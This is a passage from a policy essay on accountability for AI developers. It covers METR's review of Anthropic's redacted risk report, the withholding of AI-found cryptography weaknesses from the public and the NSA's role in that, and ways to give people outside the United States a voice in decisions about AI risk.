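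Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the material was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The concern about a roadmap could justify secrecy under a public rule, since faster rivals would add to the danger, whereas withholding commercially sensitive material protects Anthropic. The same sentence may be sensitive for both reasons, so somebody other than Anthropic should decide what to remove.

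METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also shows what inspectors can achieve when they are allowed to disagree in public. METR thought that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also said Anthropic's public report understated how much AI development was speeding up. METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

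METR met part of the standard for indirect accountability. Its staff saw hidden evidence, disagreed with the company, and told readers how much was withheld. But Anthropic set the secrecy rules, chose the inspectors, and could decline to invite them again. A legislature could keep this kind of inspection but take those three powers away from the company.

### The labs' cryptography findings

In July 2026, Anthropic published the details of two attacks its model had found on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that one attack weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication was easy to justify.

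On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement that there was no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* quotes them as "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines". A few days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had called recent discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat". These descriptions can both be true, since a serious threat need not be immediate, but the public cannot check either.

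The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their research into cryptographic weaknesses, and the agency did not immediately respond to questions about the request. The companies answered that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026). This is true if adversaries have models nearly as good. If they are a year behind, a pause would give people more time to replace the encryption before anyone else found the flaws, but it would also delay the discovery of further flaws. Only people who have seen the findings can judge whether the extra time is worth the delay, and nearly all of them work for the companies or the government.

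The companies told the government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. But the NSA has a conflict of interest as an inspector, because it protects American communications and also breaks foreign ones, so it may benefit when a flaw stays secret. It kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows to itself for years, until somebody stole and published its tool for exploiting the flaw. Criminals used that tool in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. The companies also have an interest in continuing research that displays what their models can do.

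Here the secrecy could have an end date. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, and both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. Once most of the important systems have moved, publishing the methods will do much less harm, although anyone who has stored old encrypted messages might still be able to read them. Until then, a few cryptographers who work for neither the NSA nor the labs could examine the findings and report to Congress. They could also tell the public whether the deadline for moving is early enough and whether a pause would help, without explaining how the attacks work.

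### People outside the deciding country

Most of the people affected by a licensing board in Washington couldn't vote for Congress. For example, a hospital in Nairobi may use the same encryption as one in Boston, but its managers have no vote. Americans are about 4% of humanity, so if the board counted only American deaths and accepted a risk of up to 1%, counting everyone's deaths would lower its limit to about 0.04%, assuming the benefits stayed in the United States. In practice many benefits would spread abroad too, so the difference would be smaller. Congress should at least require the board to count foreign lives in full.

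Defenders of a looser limit often reply that strict American rules would just let China take the lead. Hot Air notes that Amodei's law would bind only American companies, and expects Chinese ones to refuse Western auditors. However, Chinese companies now rely partly on following American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow. An American slowdown would therefore slow China too, and the article concludes that the United States could regulate alone without necessarily losing its lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any such lead, and so would probably need an international agreement.

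Foreigners have a few ways to protect themselves without a vote. Europeans can use access to their valuable market to influence American companies, but a small country has no such power. China and the United States have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline helps a government respond to an accident, but doesn't let it influence the decision to take the risk.

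Two older treaties offer stronger safeguards. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project that could seriously pollute its neighbours must tell them and give their citizens the same chance to comment as its own. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. International nuclear inspectors check sites in more than 150 countries without publishing those countries' secrets, and report to a board of member governments. The biggest gap in these inspections is that the main nuclear powers exclude their weapons, which contain the most dangerous material.

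Before any treaty on AI or pathogen research exists, the licensing board could notify other governments of the riskiest applications, answer their objections in its published reasons, and include a few foreign specialists among its cleared inspectors. Each extra inspector might leak a dangerous method, so the foreign specialists should see only what they need to check the board's decision. They should also be free to tell their own governments if they think the board is wrong.
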